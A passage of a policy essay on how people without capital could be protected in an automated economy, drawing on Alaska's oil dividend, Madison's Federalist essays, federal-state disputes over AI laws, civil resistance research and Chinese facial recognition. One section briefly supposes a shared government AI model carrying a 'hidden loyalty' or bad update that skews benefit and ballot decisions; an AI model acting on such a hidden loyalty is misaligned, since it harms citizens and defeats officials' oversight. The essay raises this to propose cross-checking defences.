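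The ban also stops shareholders from selling when they need money. A White House paper in the Reagan Library pointed out that the original law had assured them they could sell at fair value from 1991. Suppose a 75-year-old woman needs $15,000 to repair her roof and owns shares that pay $1,000 a year and would fetch $20,000 on an open market. If she lives another ten years, she will collect $10,000 in dividends and her heirs will get the rest of the value, but she can't repair the roof. The ban can also protect bad managers, because dissatisfied shareholders can't sell and no outsider can buy the company to replace its board.

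People born after 1971 got nothing from the original distribution unless they inherited shares. Chugach Alaska Corporation's *ANCSA* explains that later amendments let corporations issue new shares to shareholders' descendants, to elders and to people who had missed out. But new shares reduce existing shareholders' dividends. If 1,000 people share $1 million in dividends, they get $1,000 each, and admitting 1,000 descendants on equal terms cuts that to $500. A scheme that gave AI shares to everyone alive in 2030 would face the same problem by about 2050, when a generation of adults would have received nothing.

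### Alaska's dividend

Alaska's voters created the Permanent Fund in 1976 by amending the state constitution, which had prohibited setting aside revenue for particular purposes. The state must put at least 25% of its royalties and certain other income from oil and minerals into the fund, and can use the principal only for income-producing investments. The fund had grown from a first deposit of $734,000 to $91.9 billion by 2026, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026).

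The dividend came later and is set by ordinary law. The legislature first wanted to pay long-standing residents more, but in 1982 the US Supreme Court ruled that this violated the constitutional right to equal protection, so the state paid everyone eligible $1,000. The later formula takes 21% of the fund's net income over the past five years, halves it and divides the result equally among eligible residents. If the fund earned $20 billion over five years, 21% would be $4.2 billion, and half of that, shared among 600,000 people, would be $3,500 each.

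The dividend looked automatic for over three decades. In 2016, after oil prices crashed, the legislature followed the formula and approved an estimated $1.362 billion for it, but Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half. Each recipient got $1,022 instead of roughly $2,000. Overriding the veto required three-quarters of the legislature, which met in July but never voted on an override. The Associated Press (2017) reported that Walker said the cut was necessary to ensure future dividends.

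A state senator, Bill Wielechowski, and two former legislators sued, relying on the last sentence of the 1976 amendment, under which the fund's income goes to the state's general account "unless otherwise provided by law". They argued that the dividend formula was such a law, so the money should move automatically, without a yearly vote or the risk of a veto. In 2017 the state supreme court rejected this in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska*. The judges found that the amendment let the state set aside money going into the fund but did not mention setting aside money coming out. Without another amendment, the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs". The judges also noted that the legislature had approved the money every year since 1982, apparently to avoid this legal question. The dividend had looked automatic only because no governor had previously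 cut it.

The constitution therefore protects the fund's principal and the flow of oil money into it, but not the payments to residents. The state has not followed the formula since 2015. Between 2017 and 2024, the dividend ranged from $992 in 2020 to $3,284 in 2022, when oil prices were high, according to the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*. KTOO's *Hey Alaskans, it's time to file for your PFD* (2026) reported that the 2025 payment of $1,000 was the smallest ever after adjusting for inflation.

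In 2026 the formula would have paid each person about $3,800 and cost $2.4 billion in total, according to KTOO's *House committee OKs $3,800 dividend that would spend half of state savings* (2026). A House committee included the $3,800 dividend in its draft budget, the full House cut it to about $1,500, and the Senate proposed $1,000 plus a $150 energy rebate. Nearly 600,000 people ended up with $1,000 plus $200 for energy costs, according to Newsroom America's *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). The $1,000 dividends cost about $600 million, equal to 16% of the $3.8 billion the fund sent to the state.

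Legislators had a respectable reason for this. In KTOO's *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices* (2026), Senator Bert Stedman said that schools were "literally falling apart" and asked whether people would rather have a school or a large cheque. The Senate's president added that without the fund's money the state would need an income or sales tax. But a smaller dividend is rather like a tax that falls hardest on poor families. The 2026 dividend is $2,800 per person below the formula amount, so a family of four loses $11,200, which is 22% of an income of $50,000 but 2% of an income of $500,000.

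Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed ending the yearly fight over dividends by writing a new formula into Alaska's constitution. Half of what the state draws from the fund each year would have gone to dividends of about $3,200 each. The amendment needed approval from two-thirds of both houses and then a popular vote, according to KTOO's *Dunleavy introduces sales tax, new dividend formula* (2026). Legislators rejected his wider plan, which included a sales tax, as unrealistic. Alaskans were discussing another amendment in November 2026, according to Keithley's *The Weekly Top 3 (11.16.2026)* (2026).

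### What kept ownership spread?

Limits on sale seem to matter a great deal, and so does who can lift them. The Dawes Act initially banned sales for 25 years, and the 1971 settlement for 20. Federal officials could lift the Dawes ban for one owner at a time, and buyers had a strong incentive to encourage this. Alaska Native shareholders have to decide together, so a buyer would need to persuade a majority of them. The same rule could apply to the clerk's shares. If she needed cash in an emergency, a public fund could, for example, lend her up to two years' dividends and recover the money from later ones, so that she would lose income for a while but keep the shares.

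Votes helped owners who could use them together. Small Russian shareholders could in principle vote out a director, but they had little information about the company and no easy way to find one another. Alaska Native shareholders often live in the same villages, and the law keeps control among them when shares pass to outsiders. A hundred million people with a few AI shares each would be in a position more like that of the Russian shareholders unless they had an organisation to act for them.

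Alaska's constitution has protected the Permanent Fund's principal, which nobody has spent, but it doesn't protect the dividend, which politicians have repeatedly cut. Adding the dividend to the constitution would make it safer, but would take money that Alaskans might need for schools in a bad year. The state's founders had prohibited earmarking because they wanted elected politicians to weigh each use of public money against the others. Under Dunleavy's plan, the dividend and public services would each get half of whatever the state drew from the fund, so both would share the risk of a bad year.

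Alaska is also a test of whether recipients who vote can protect a payment. About 84% of the population received the dividend in 2024, so few programmes could have a larger constituency. The state has paid it every year since 1982, but recipients have not been able to keep it at the level set by law. A large body of voters may therefore be better at keeping a payment in place than at protecting its size. An opinion piece, Peninsula Clarion's *Alaska’s win-win constitutional solution* (2026), attributes the lower payments to families having no organised way to fight back. Another explanation is that many of them don't want to, since they also send their children to public schools and would pay any new tax.

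The Supreme Court's ruling on equal treatment may protect Alaskans more than the number of people who receive the dividend does. A governor can cut everyone's dividend, but he would struggle to justify cutting it only in cities that voted against him. This fits the argument that constitutional limits hold better when a ruler can't single out his victims.

These comparisons are suggestive at best. Three of the schemes are American, all four began in very different circumstances, and each had several features that might explain how it turned out. The Alaska Native corporations, for instance, had both a ban on sales and courts that enforced property rights.

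### Would the same designs work without jobs?

Most people in these schemes could also earn a living from work. A Russian who sold her voucher might still have a wage, and the Alaskan dividend is a bonus for most working families. Without wages, more people would need to borrow, and someone who can borrow only at 30% a year has good reason to sell a share that yields 5%. A ban on sales would therefore do both more good and more harm.

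The Native Americans who were allotted land under the Dawes Act come closest to being people whose work nobody needs. Settlers and railway companies wanted their land and had little need for their work. The owners were also too few to win elections, and many couldn't vote at all. Conquest and racism make the Act a poor model for distributing shares to a whole population, most of whom would be voters. Still, it suggests that legal title can mean little when powerful people want the asset and have no reason to keep its owners content.

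Alaska resembles an automated economy in a different way, because its government depends mainly on income from capital. The fund supplies about two-thirds of the state's unrestricted revenue, and residents pay no state income tax. Yet the state has kept funding schools and paying dividends, which counts against the idea that a government loses interest in people as soon as it stops taxing their wages. But Alaska still needs teachers, nurses and oil workers, who can move to another state if it treats them badly.

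People who lived entirely on a dividend would probably defend it much harder than Alaskans defend theirs, but the government would also be more tempted to cut it. If 600,000 people each received $30,000 a year, cutting the payment by a tenth would save $1.8 billion, slightly more than Alaska saved in 2026 by paying $1,000 instead of $3,800. A guarantee for people in that position would need to protect the payment and its formula as well as the fund.

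## Is abuse harder to coordinate across a large country?

In 2016 Alaska's governor halved a payment to every eligible resident with a single veto. If all 50 states helped run a national payment, a president would need many more people's cooperation to stop it. Americans have argued since 1787 about whether a large, divided country protects its citizens in this way. Such protection would be welcome to a payroll clerk, for example, because it doesn't obviously depend on anyone needing her work.

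### A large republic with many interests

In *Federalist 10* (1787), Madison discussed how to control factions, groups of citizens who share a passion or interest that goes against other people's rights or the common good. He thought factions were unavoidable in a free country, mainly because people own different kinds and amounts of property. He believed a government could only limit the damage, and he expected a large republic to do this better than a small one.

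Madison thought abuse would be harder to coordinate across a large country, partly because a large country contains more interests. Suppose farmers make up 60% of the voters in one state and want to cancel their debts at the lenders' expense. If nine other states of the same size live by fishing, trade and manufacturing, the farmers are only 6% of the country's voters and have to win over people who want other things. Madison also thought that even a majority with a common motive would struggle to discover its size and act together. People with a dishonest purpose distrust each other, and he expected the distrust to grow with the number of people whose agreement they needed.

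*The Federalist 51* (1788), which Madison almost certainly wrote, adds a "double security". Americans divide power between the state and national governments, and each government divides its share among separate branches. The state and national governments therefore restrain each other, while each government's branches restrain one another. The essay warns that splitting the Union into smaller ones would make it easier for majorities to oppress people.

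Madison's argument about size concerns majorities. He thought elections would be enough to control minorities, who might obstruct the government and disturb the country but would be outvoted. The dominant group in an automated economy would be a small minority, and its members could meet around one table however large the country was. Size might even help them by dividing everyone else, because people living on transfers would be spread across different states, belong to different churches and disagree about much besides money. Madison would have counted that division as a success, since his examples of "wicked" projects that a large republic would frustrate include cancelling debts and dividing property equally. He might well have added Bernie Sanders' plan to take half the stock of the largest AI companies.

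His argument does apply to owners who need many helpers. Owners might need the votes of 60% of the country to strip the other 40% of its payments, much as the ruler in Weingast's game needs bystanders to stand aside. Such a majority is harder to assemble in a varied country. They might also need thousands of officials, any of whom could reveal the plan. But AI can reduce the number of helpers they need, and plotters have less reason to distrust each other when there are only six of them.

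Madison also considered protecting minorities from the majority by giving power to a ruler who doesn't depend on the people. He thought this a poor safeguard, because such a ruler could just as easily side with the oppressors. The same objection applies to trusting a well-meaning AI company to look after everyone.

### Brutus's objection

Five weeks before *Federalist 10*, an opponent of the Constitution writing as "Brutus" made the opposite case. In his essay, which appears in the Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *Brutus and Publius on the Nature of the Union*, he argued that people trust a free government because they know their rulers, can hold them responsible and can remove them. In a country as large as the United States, he argued, citizens would know few of their rulers and little of what they did. People in Georgia and New Hampshire would not know each other's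 minds, so they could not combine to vote their representatives out. Officials who commanded the army, collected the revenue and issued pardons could enrich themselves without answering for it.

Brutus also expected a distant government to have trouble enforcing its laws. A free republic relies on citizens to help its magistrates, and people who distrusted their rulers would stop helping. The government would then need an army to enforce the law, which was the outcome he dreaded most. Loyal AI forces would also let a distrusted government enforce its laws without its citizens' help.

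Madison and Brutus agree that distance makes it hard for people to act together, but Madison was thinking of oppressors and Brutus of their victims. Who is right depends on which side has to organise more people. A majority that wants to rob its creditors needs millions. A president and five executives with capable AI may need very few, while the people who want to stop them may still need millions, so Brutus describes the clerk's position better.

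A reform in Denmark offers some modern support for his view. The national government merged some municipalities and left others alone, so *Jurisdiction Size and Local Democracy* could compare survey answers from before and after the change. People whose municipality had grown became less confident that they could understand and take part in politics. However, the survey did not measure whether their officials behaved any worse.

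### Are large countries freer?

*Size and Democracy* (1973), by the political scientists Robert Dahl and Edward Tufte, provided the framework for later research. They argued that a citizen has more influence over the decisions of a small political unit, but a large one can deal with more of the problems that matter to her, so no single size is best. Carsten Anckar, in a 2020 review of newer work, calls their book rich in theory but short of data.

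Dahl and Tufte also restated Madison's claim as the hypothesis that a single interest is less likely to dominate a larger country. In *Small Polities*, Dag Anckar (2009) looked for such dominance in 41 states with fewer than a million people. He divided their recent history, from 1972 at the earliest, into 73 periods. In a parliamentary system with parties, he counted a party as dominant if it held at least three-quarters of the cabinet seats for at least four-fifths of a period. He found no dominance in 42 of the 73 periods, and democracies avoided it in the great majority of cases. Small countries can therefore avoid permanent rule by one faction. But the study covers only small countries, so Madison could still be right that large ones do better, and a party that shares the cabinet can still mistreat a minority.

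For *Population and Politics*, Gerring and Veenendaal (2020) combined worldwide databases with nearly 200 interviews in the smallest states, which the databases often leave out. They compared countries with each other, and states and towns within the same country. Larger populations go with more political parties, shorter terms for leaders and less vote-buying. Power is also less concentrated, on measures such as federalism, a second legislative chamber and the share of revenue that local governments control. *A general theory of power concentration* (Gerring, Maguire and Jaeger, 2018) reported a similar pattern across most of the world's countries since the nineteenth century. It attributes this pattern to the greater variety of large populations and to differences in trust, since people who trust the central government less want firmer limits on it.

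Those results support Madison, but others in the same book support Brutus. People in larger units vote less, have less contact with their representatives and trust politicians less. Ethnic minorities in larger units also have fewer representatives relative to their numbers, which is some evidence against the idea that size protects minorities. Overall, Gerring and Veenendaal found no relationship between population and democracy, whereas most earlier studies had found small countries more democratic. Their concluding chapter, *How Scale Matters* (2020), describes several trade-offs, including one between wide participation and strong competition for office.

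The lack of a relationship could mean that the good and bad effects of size cancel out, or that neither matters much. Carsten Anckar adds that the book ignores land area, which may matter more than population, and relies too heavily on the United States for its evidence on units within countries. The measures of dispersed power also mostly count formal arrangements, so a second chamber appears in the data whether or not its members would defy a president.

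### States that sheltered oppression

Dividing a country into states can protect oppressors too. In *Paths Out of Dixie* (2015), the political scientist Robert Mickey describes the 11 states of the former Confederacy as authoritarian enclaves inside a democratic country. From the 1890s, a single party ran each state and kept nearly all Black citizens and many poor white citizens from voting.

Madison partly predicted this, since he expected smaller political units to oppress people more readily. But in 1900 most people in Mississippi and South Carolina were Black, so a minority was oppressing a majority. Madison had trusted elections to prevent that, but they couldn't because the minority decided who could vote. Non-owners who rely on their numbers are vulnerable in the same way.

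Edward Gibson's *Boundary Control* (2012), which compares the South with provinces in Argentina and a state in Mexico, explains how such enclaves survive. Local rulers try to keep conflicts local, where they control the police, the courts and the election offices, while their opponents look for allies in the national capital. Southern rulers had allies there too. Southern members of Congress faced so little competition at home that they kept their seats for decades and rose by seniority to chair powerful committees, and they used the Senate's rules to block civil rights bills.

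National power eventually ended the enclaves. In 1944 the Supreme Court struck down the all-white primaries that had decided most southern elections. The Voting Rights Act later helped raise the share of Mississippi's eligible Black adults who were registered to vote from about 7% in 1964 to about 60% in 1967. A weaker central government would have been less able to threaten the rest of the country, but also less able to help Black Mississippians.

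Many Black southerners left before the federal government acted. About six million moved to other regions between 1910 and 1970, often to take factory jobs. In a country with many states, people can leave one for another, but this depends on another state wanting them. A family that lives on transfers would cost its new state money and might not be welcome.

### Fifty decisions or one?

Suppose that a president's plan works only if every state government cooperates, and each has a 90% chance of complying. If the states decide independently, the chance that all 50 comply is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The chance is very different if fewer independent decisions settle the matter:

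| Who decides | Independent decisions | Chance that the plan goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Each state government | 50 | 0.5% |
| Ten groups of states that each follow a leader | 10 | 35% |
| The leaders of two national parties | 2 | 81% |
| Whoever runs one central system | 1 | 90% |

A country with 50 states is safe from coordinated abuse when the states make their own decisions, but not when they follow a party leader's orders, even if its population is the same in both cases. Adding another 50 states that followed those orders would not make it any safer. China and India both have about 1.4 billion people and around 30 provinces or states. China's ruling party chooses the leaders of its provinces, while Indian voters elect state governments, which are often run by the national government's opponents.

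States' decisions can also become correlated without any change in who governs them. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a war scare in which every state complies, and that otherwise each state independently has an 80% chance of complying. Each state still complies 90% of the time on average, but all 50 comply about half the time, compared with about once in 200 if they always decided independently.

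American states are less independent than they used to be. Ashbrook's *A Sober View of Human Nature* (2026), an essay on *Federalist 10*, explains that Madison expected legislators to put their districts' interests ahead of any national creed. For much of American history they did, and a Democrat from a coal state could vote for coal and keep his seat. Social media, national controversies and primaries that reward the most fervent candidates have since made both parties narrower and more uniform, which moves the country towards the two-party case.

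States may also find it harder to resist a president if they depend on federal money. *Federalist 51* argues that members of each branch should have as little say as possible in appointing members of the others, and should not depend on them for their pay. American states choose their own leaders but get about a third of their revenue from the federal government. A governor who would refuse a president's request on its merits may give in if refusing would cost her state's hospitals $2 billion.

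The table also assumes that the president needs every state to comply, but often he needs only some. If he wants to detain people only in states that support him, the others can't stop him by refusing to take part. In 2020 Donald Trump would have had to reverse the results in at least three states to avoid losing the electoral college. If three states had each had a 90% chance of complying, his chance of success would have been 0.9³, or 73%. None complied. Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, a fellow Republican, refused Trump's request to "find" enough votes to win the state, so belonging to the president's party doesn't guarantee that an official will comply.

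Elections are probably the best American example of divided authority making abuse harder to coordinate. About 10,000 counties, towns and other local bodies run them, and nobody can give an order that changes the count in all of them. But an honest count in Ohio doesn't correct a dishonest one in Georgia, so the security of a close election depends on the few places that decide it.

### What would AI do to distance?

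Rulers of large countries have always had trouble finding out what distant officials are doing. Suppose a county official quietly leaves ten families off an eviction list. If inspectors check a random 2% of decisions, they have an 18% chance of noticing (1 − 0.98¹⁰), and she may decide to risk it. If AI reads every file and compares it with the list, she will almost certainly lose her job. Officials who now protect people by being slow or forgetful would have to refuse openly, and fewer would dare.

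Politics in very small countries gives some idea of the effects of close monitoring. In *Clientelism in small states*, Veenendaal and Corbett studied how Caribbean and Pacific politicians trade favours for support, and found that smallness makes it easier to check whether people keep their side of the bargain. Corbett, Veenendaal and Connell drew on 112 interviews with political elites in small states and found that leaders tend to dominate their governments and that patronage is common.

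But island voters also have power over their politicians. Elections there can turn on a handful of votes, so a minister may lose his seat if one family switches sides, and Veenendaal and Corbett conclude that smallness strengthens clients against their patrons. AI could let a president watch 300 million people as closely as an island politician watches 3,000, but it would not make each person's vote more valuable to him, which is the main compensation for being watched in a small country.

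AI can also reduce the number of independent decisions when many offices use the same model. All 50 states might keep their own benefits agencies, with their own laws and staff, but buy the same company's model to decide who qualifies. A hidden loyalty or a bad update in that model would then affect every agency. Elections would face the same risk if thousands of local offices used one system to check the signatures on postal ballots. Every office would make the same errors, and rejecting 1% more ballots from certain neighbourhoods could decide the result in a close state.

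Sharing a model has advantages, since a county with four employees can't build its own, and one well-tested system may make fewer mistakes than 50 mediocre ones. The offices can keep some independence by having trained people recheck a random sample of cases. Keeping the paper ballots also helps, because people can recount them without the software.

### Who holds the records?

A central system needs central records, but American governments have traditionally kept theirs separate. The federal tax office holds records of income, while the states hold records of food aid and voter registration. In March 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to share unclassified records with each other and to obtain "unfettered access" to data from federally funded state programmes. His stated purpose was to stop waste and fraud. Merged records do help with that, since it is hard to catch someone claiming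 the same benefit in two states without comparing their lists.

Courts have blocked some of this and allowed some. In June 2025 the Supreme Court let staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team that Trump set up, see Social Security records while a lawsuit continued. In January 2026 government lawyers disclosed that a member of the team had signed an agreement with a political group that hoped to overturn election results in some states. They said the Social Security Administration had not seen evidence that the group received any records.

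States that held the records themselves had more success. In 2025 the Department of Agriculture demanded personal details of everyone who had received food aid. Most Republican-led states complied, while about 20 states, nearly all with Democratic leaders, went to court. In October a federal judge in California stopped the department from withholding money from those states over their refusal. In January 2026 another federal judge in the state dismissed a Justice Department lawsuit seeking California's full voter list, and the department appealed. Such victories can be partial. In August 2025 a judge blocked immigration officials from getting Medicaid records from states that had sued, but later allowed them to receive basic details such as addresses.

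Party predicted most states' answers about the food-aid records, so the states did not decide independently. Even so, the federal government had to ask them, which gave opponents time to sue and the public a chance to hear about it. It could search its own agencies' records much more quietly. A database combining benefit records and voter lists would help a president who wanted to punish opponents without cutting off whole cities, because many states' lists include each voter's party.

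Rules on how officials may use merged records offer some protection, but the next president can change many of those rules. Keeping the records in different places is a more durable protection. A state can answer a narrow question, such as whether a particular person also claims benefits there, without handing over its whole list. This makes fraud checks slower and more expensive, but the tradeoff seems reasonable.

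### Can Washington override state AI laws?

State attorneys general can enforce their states' AI laws without the president's approval, but federal officials have tried to override those laws since 2025. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December Trump signed an order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws.

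Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the White House asked Congress in March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that state laws like Colorado's give way where they conflict with federal regulation. EPIC, which campaigns for privacy and civil liberties, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to cancel state laws.

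Pressure may work even without that authority. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its AI Act with a law that mainly requires notices, and EPIC complained that the change removed important safety and testing requirements. The AI developer xAI and the Justice Department had both sued, but no court had ruled. Colorado may have had other reasons for the change, but a state that expects an expensive lawsuit has some reason to back down before it loses in court.

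A statute would settle the question of authority. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a bill to override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July, covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would stop states from imposing new duties on these developers concerning openness about risks, outside audits or incident reports. States could still regulate the businesses that use AI, protect children and set conditions for their own purchases.

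The November elections made a broad override less likely. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress and will hold 30 of the 50 governorships. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would turn the bill's override into a federal minimum, or "floor", which would replace weaker state laws and keep those that protect people more than the bill does. Three days later the National Governors Association asked Congress to let Washington handle national and international risks while states govern AI in areas they already oversee, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. At the end of November Trahan had not released the full text, and any bill that passes will need Trump's signature or enough votes to overcome his veto.

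*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate on 1 December in which Matt Schruers of the technology trade group CCIA argued for a consistent national standard. He said that conflicting rules cost small companies the most and could drive some services out of certain states. His group counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. It also claims that overriding them would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035, but nearly all of that is tax revenue that depends on the group's assumption of faster AI adoption. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, answered that states can test different approaches, and that even a three-year override is too long because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

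Fiefia's point about speed is good, but the states' independence matters more to non-owners. If a federal law is the only law, one decision in Washington not to enforce it removes the protection everywhere. If states can enforce their own rules, an abusive company has to worry about all of them. If each of 50 state attorneys general independently had only a 10% chance of suing the company, the chance that at least one would sue is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%.

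A federal minimum preserves this and also deals with the problem of the Jim Crow South, because no state can offer its residents less than the minimum. It would not give Schruers the single rulebook he wants, and judges would sometimes have to decide which of two different laws protects people more. A state law that requires yearly audits and a federal law that requires faster incident reports may be impossible to rank. The bill could avoid some of these disputes by letting both requirements apply unless a company can't obey both.

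### Could AI help the states resist?

Six plotters can already talk to each other easily. Officials in each of the 50 states find it much harder to follow what is happening in the other 49, so easier communication and analysis might help these officials more than the plotters.

Suppose each state normally sees 30 unexplained stoppages of federal benefits a month, and somebody in Washington begins cutting off selected opponents, raising the figure to 40 in each state. An official in one state could easily put this down to chance, since the count often varies between 20 and 40. But the national total rises from 1,500 to 2,000, and chance alone would rarely change it by more than about 80. AI could sort through the complaints in every state and pick out the unexplained ones. The states could then find the pattern by sharing only their monthly counts, without building another national database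 of personal records.

States can also do more than individuals about what they find. They have lawyers, tax revenue and police of their own, and they can sue together, as they did over food aid. A small state that can't afford 20 specialists in federal benefits might be able to use a good model for much of their work. But if the president controls the payment system, people may go without money for months while a lawsuit goes through the courts. A state with savings could pay them in the meantime and try to recover the cost later.

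None of this helps if the software that looks for abuse comes from a company with a reason to hide it. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues want to apply federalism to AI, with several centres of authority checking governments, companies and the most powerful AI systems. On a small scale, states could divide the complaints among models from different developers and have a second model recheck a sample of each model's labels. If one model labels 40 stoppages as routine and another finds no explanation for them, an official can telephone the 40 people and ask what happened.

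## Can citizens still organise to defend themselves?

A state official who discovers that the president is cutting off political opponents' benefits can sue. Ordinary people need some way to respond too, especially if the official supports the president. *Civic capacity* is citizens' ability to learn of an abuse of power, agree to act together, and then impose consequences on those responsible.

Serbians went through all three in about two weeks in 2000. President Slobodan Milošević's election commission announced that his challenger had fallen just short of an outright win. Opposition parties and independent monitors had added up the results from polling stations and found that the challenger had won. The opposition called a general strike, and miners at Kolubara, whose coal produced about half of Serbia's electricity, stopped work. On 5 October hundreds of thousands of people converged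 on Belgrade. Most of the police declined to fire on them, and Milošević conceded the next day.

| Step | What citizens have relied on | Whose work it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Learning of an abuse | The press, court records, leaks, word of mouth | Journalists, and officials who see the abuse from inside |
| Agreeing to act | Unions, parties, churches, associations | Organisers, often in workplaces where people already know each other |
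| Imposing a cost | Strikes, boycotts, protests, votes, refusal by soldiers and officials | Workers, soldiers and officials, except in the case of votes |

Citizens must complete all three steps to succeed, so a low chance at any one step keeps their overall chance low. Suppose people have an 80% chance of learning of an abuse, a 50% chance of then agreeing to act, and a 40% chance of making their action hurt those responsible. Multiplied together, these give a 16% chance of success. If automation cuts the last figure to 5%, the overall chance falls to 2%, and even perfect information and organisation would raise it only to 5%.

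### How often do mass movements win?

The best-known evidence comes from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008), which compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Most of them tried to bring down a government or win control of a territory. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. The result surprised Chenoweth, according to *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social, political change* (Harvard Gazette, 2019).

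*The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) extends the count to 628 campaigns up to 2019. A campaign counts as nonviolent if it relied overwhelmingly on unarmed methods, although about 40% of these also had a violent fringe. It counts as a success if its own actions achieved its aim within a year of its peak. Of the 565 campaigns that had ended, 51% of the nonviolent ones succeeded outright and 33% failed, compared with 26% and 61% of the violent ones. The rest had limited success. The figures leave out thousands of campaigns with smaller aims, such as higher wages or a change of policy, so they are weak evidence about a movement that only wants its payments back.

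Both nonviolent and violent campaigns have become less successful. Since 2010, fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns and 8% of violent ones have succeeded. The Ash Center's Nonviolent Action Lab reports that about 90% of mass movements demanding democracy have been defeated over the same period.

Chenoweth attributes the decline more to changes in the movements than to cleverer governments. In the 1990s the average nonviolent campaign drew 2.7% of the population at its peak, compared with 1.3% after 2010. Organisers can now fill a square within days through social media, so they often march before they have an organisation that could sustain a strike or negotiate. Marches are also less disruptive than strikes. Hospital workers in Hong Kong struck in February 2020, at the start of an epidemic, when the government could not do without them. They demanded that it close the border with mainland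 China, and it shut all but three checkpoints.

Other researchers question the original comparison. Failed peaceful movements may leave fewer traces than failed rebellions. In *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, Dworschak (2023) reproduced the main results and then examined how much overlooking such cases could matter. According to the *3.5% rule* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, Alexei Anisin objects that the data omit some failed peaceful uprisings, some successful violent revolutions, and the part that stones and burning cars played in some victories.

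In the harshest criticism, *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, Crabtree and Holbein (2026) report that some of the original results were wrong in ways that favoured nonviolence, and that others don't survive modest changes to the statistical models. They conclude that the data offer no clear basis for thinking peaceful campaigns are substantially more effective than violent ones, though they don't claim that nonviolence backfires. Chenoweth and Stephan evidently disagree. Chenoweth's *Data Projects* lists their August 2026 working paper, "Evidence for the Effectiveness of Nonviolent Resistance is Surprisingly Strong". Whoever is right about the comparison, a population that has lost its economic leverage would start from a success rate that was already falling.

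Activists often cite a finding from the same research that governments almost always give way once 3.5% of the population joins a campaign's peak event. One organiser told Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) that the 3.5% figure had become "kind of a golden rule". In the United States, 3.5% is about 12 million people. The "No Kings" protests of June 2025 drew nearly 2%, according to Convergence's *Magic Number*.

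In *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, Chenoweth (2024) is more cautious than the activists and calls the rule a tendency rather than a law. A movement in Bahrain failed although more than 6% of the population took part at its peak, and most successful movements never reached 3.5%. Cause and effect are hard to separate, because people are more willing to join a movement that already seems to be winning. The threshold also comes from countries that needed their people's work. Twelve million people who live on transfers can mostly only protest in the streets, because they can't stop trains, hospitals and tax collection by striking, as twelve million workers can.

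### What if the police are machines?

Chenoweth argues that big, varied movements win by drawing away people the government depends on. A large crowd is more likely to include a soldier's friends and cousins. In Serbia, security forces refused to shoot. In South Africa, many white business owners came out in support of the anti-apartheid movement after strikes, boycotts and foreign sanctions. In Sudan in 2019, unions and professional associations stopped cooperating with the government.

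Governments used lethal violence against 92% of nonviolent campaigns after 2007, compared with 80% between 1900 and 2006, according to Peace Science Digest. But they carried out mass killings against only 23% of nonviolent campaigns between 1955 and 2013, compared with 68% of violent ones. Soldiers' reluctance to massacre unarmed people may partly explain the difference, though governments also have more to fear from armed rebellions.

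Killing protesters can backfire. In *Why Gen-Z Is Rising*, Chenoweth and Cebul (2026) describe how Bangladesh's government killed hundreds of people in July 2024. Public outrage then grew until the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, fled in August. Outrage has this effect when it reaches people the ruler needs. If machines did the shooting instead of people, outrage would have to reach the technicians who maintain the machines, business owners, rival politicians, foreign governments or voters.

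There would be few technicians, so a ruler could pay them well and watch them closely. A split between officials and company owners is more promising, since each side has reason to fear the other. Protesters might then give one side an excuse to move against the other, but the winners would owe them very little.

Crowds could still physically obstruct an AI owner, for example by blocking the road to a data centre. If the blockade costs the owner $5 million a day and automated police can clear it for $100,000, they will probably do so within hours. Human police might cost about the same, but the officers might refuse to clear it, and other units might follow their example.

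### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Governments can also stop crowds from forming. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied whether facial recognition did this in China. The study identified 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports, and examined nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*. After unrest in an area, its local government bought more facial-recognition software and more high-resolution cameras.

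The places that bought the most cameras were often the ones with the most unrest, which made it harder to show that the purchases reduced unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore used weather, since some weather makes protests more likely and officials can't control it. In areas that had already invested heavily in facial recognition, the same weather led to less unrest than elsewhere. MIT News' *How AI-tocracy emerges* also reports that firms produced about 49% more software products in the two years after winning a government contract, so the demand for political control also helped to improve the technology.

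This evidence is indirect, and a database of news reports will miss protests that censors kept out of the news. It also covers only the past. Facial recognition mainly identifies people who have already turned up to protest, and police officers still had to find them. AI that reads private messages could identify people who are only thinking of going.

The Chinese results are a reason to blame governments somewhat more than Chenoweth does for the recent failures of protest movements. If people stay at home because a camera might recognise them, the government is partly responsible for the small turnout. Chenoweth makes the related point that social media help protesters find each other but also help the police find them.

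### Who gains from AI that persuades?

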